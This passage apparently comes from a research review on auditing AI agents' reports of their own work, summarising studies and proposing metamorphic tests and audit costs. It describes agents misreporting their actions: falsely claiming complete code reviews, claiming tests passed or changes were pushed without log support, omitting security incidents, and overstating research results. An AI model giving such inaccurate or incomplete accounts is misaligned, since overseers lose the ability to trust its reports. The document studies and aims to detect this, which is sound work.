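None of these three studies examined what agents say about themselves. Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour in agentic evaluations, but describing finished work should be easier because the record of it is usually still in the model's context. Several studies from 2026 checked agents' reports against logs. Comparing a report with the log of the same run uses the log as an oracle, so it is not metamorphic testing.

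Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a collection of proofs. Each task involved between 100 and 519 scored files, which fitted within the models' context windows. The researchers used the log to see which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model judged that 622 of the 774 final reports (80.4%) did not disclose this.

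Some of these reports claimed a complete review, and others did not mention the gap. The table shows six of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
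| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

A claim to have read every file is false if the agent skipped some. Not mentioning the skipped files is harder to classify, because a report, like an explanation, can leave something out without being false. But the task asked each agent to describe how it had scoped its review, so leaving out a gap it knew about was misleading.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The overall rates of false claims may be higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce them reliably.

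In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models with the same files and the same task, and changed only one instruction. In half of the 1,200 runs, the main agent had to delegate work to subagents (other agents that it starts), and in the other half it was not allowed to. With delegation, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which means that when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to disclose it.

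In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions. The sessions had a median of 59 actions, and the final reports had a median of four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving actions out is not a fault in itself, since a report listing every action would be as long as the log. But some of the claims were false. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, and another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository when the log contained no such command.

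Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more closely its report resembled the plan instead of the actions (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation follows from how they measured resemblance. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the report can score as closer to the plan only when the agent skipped or reordered planned steps. The finding is therefore a good reason to run an experiment, but weak evidence that abandoned plans cause false reports.

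Deciding whether a log supports a claim is hard to automate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a language model's verdicts on 99 claims with those made by hand. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the manual check. Measured against the human verdicts, the model wrongly accepted 37 claims and wrongly rejected 7, so an audit that relied on it would miss many false reports.

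Reports can also leave out serious events. In the experiment with planted code, the code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of them, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security problem, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. Users notice such errors too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examined failures that users had described, 10.3% of which involved an agent misreporting its own actions.

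Research agents may have the most opportunity to overstate, because they interpret results in their reports as well as list actions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing, yet the agents overstated their results in their write-ups. To expose this kind of error, someone would have to check whether the experiments supported the conclusions, as well as read a log of commands.

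### Relations for an agent's report

Checking a report against a log can show that the report is true, but not that it depends on what happened. Suppose an agent ends every report with "all tests pass". If the tests pass in 90% of its sessions, the statement will match the logs 90% of the time, even though it gives the reader no information about whether the tests passed in a particular session. To discover this, the tester has to change what happened and see whether the report changes too. Logs also rarely contain an agent's reasons for an action, so the oracle problem remains for reports about those reasons.

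The table lists six relations for agents' reports. Only the first was used in an experiment described here, and the other five are proposals.

| Change | Expected result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the report in different words | The same claims about what the agent did | Tested in part |
| Remove a step that the report mentions | The claim about that step disappears | Proposal |
| Change a step's result from success to failure | The report describes a failure | Proposal |
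| Insert a serious action, such as deleting a customer's data | The report mentions it | Proposal |
| Replace the plan but keep the actions | The same claims about what the agent did | Proposal |
| Change the fact that the agent gave as its reason for a choice, then rerun from that point | A different choice | Proposal |

The partial test of the first relation comes from *The Agent Knew*, although the paper does not describe it as one. It compared a plain request for the final report with three others. One reminded the agent to check the report against its actions, another supplied an automatic list of those actions, and the third told the agent not to claim anything that the record did not support. The agent's actions were the same in every version, so the reports could reasonably differ in how much they disclosed, but they should not have contradicted each other. The reminder to check the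 report increased the number of lies, so adding one as a safeguard could make reports worse.

Suppose a tester applies the second relation to a coding agent (the numbers here are invented). The agent runs a test suite, sees that 214 tests passed, saves its changes and writes its report. The tester restores the state just before the report and generates 50 reports, of which 46 include the claim that the agent ran the tests. The tester then removes the test command and its output from the log and generates 50 more. If 31 of these still include the claim, it is false in all 31, and it was probably true only by luck in many of the original 46.

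The claim being tested must be about the removed action. "I ran the tests" is false once the step is gone, but "the code passes its tests" might still be true. The tester must also remove every later trace of the step, such as a message that reads "tests are green, saving now", or the agent could reasonably infer that it had run the tests. As a control, the tester can remove a step that the report does not mention and count how often the claim about the tests disappears anyway. Reports mention few actions, so the tester needs to read the original report before choosing a step to remove.

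Replacing the plan would test whether abandoned plans influence reports. The tester would take a session in which the agent planned to update 15 files but updated 12, and change the plan to 12 files. If fewer reports then claimed 15 updates, the false claims came at least partly from the plan. The edited session would still have to make sense, because otherwise the agent might comment on a mismatch between its plan and its actions.

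The last relation is the decisive-factor relation from the loan example, applied to a single step of a longer task. Suppose the travel agent reports that it chose Bob's $300 flight because it was the cheapest. The tester restarts the run from just before the search and raises that flight's price to $600, which makes the $500 flight the cheapest. If the agent still books the $600 flight, price was not the deciding reason.

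### What an audit costs

The price of a run varies widely. Each of Gupta's episodes used about 2,500 tokens and cost 2 cents with GPT-4o. Bhardwaj assumes $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on unpublished research questions.

A small audit of one end-state relation might use ten tasks, each with 20 runs of the original request and 20 of the reworded one, for 400 runs in total.

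| Type of task | Assumed cost per run | Cost of 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Short simulated task | $0.02 | $8 |
| Complex task on a leading model | $5 to $15 | $2,000 to $6,000 |
| Research project lasting several days | $3,000 | $1.2 million |

With 200 runs of each version, the audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, if the runs were independent. Runs of the same task are not fully independent, so adding tasks would help more than adding runs of each task. Detecting the same fall on one particular task would take far more runs of that task. Bhardwaj estimates about 100 per version, but the paper's formula gives 190.

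Relations that change only the log or the final request are much cheaper to test, because the agent doesn't have to repeat the work. Suppose an auditor already has 200 logs of 100,000 tokens each, and the model costs $5 per million input tokens. The input for each report then costs about $0.50, so generating reports from all the original logs and an edited copy of each would cost 400 × $0.50 = $200, plus a little for the output.

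People's time would cost more. If each of the 200 edited logs takes three minutes to check and each of 100 claims takes five minutes to judge by hand, the work comes to about 18 hours, or $1,100 at $60 an hour, which brings the total to about $1,300. An auditor without stored logs would also have to pay for the 200 original runs, which adds $1,000 to $3,000 for complex tasks.
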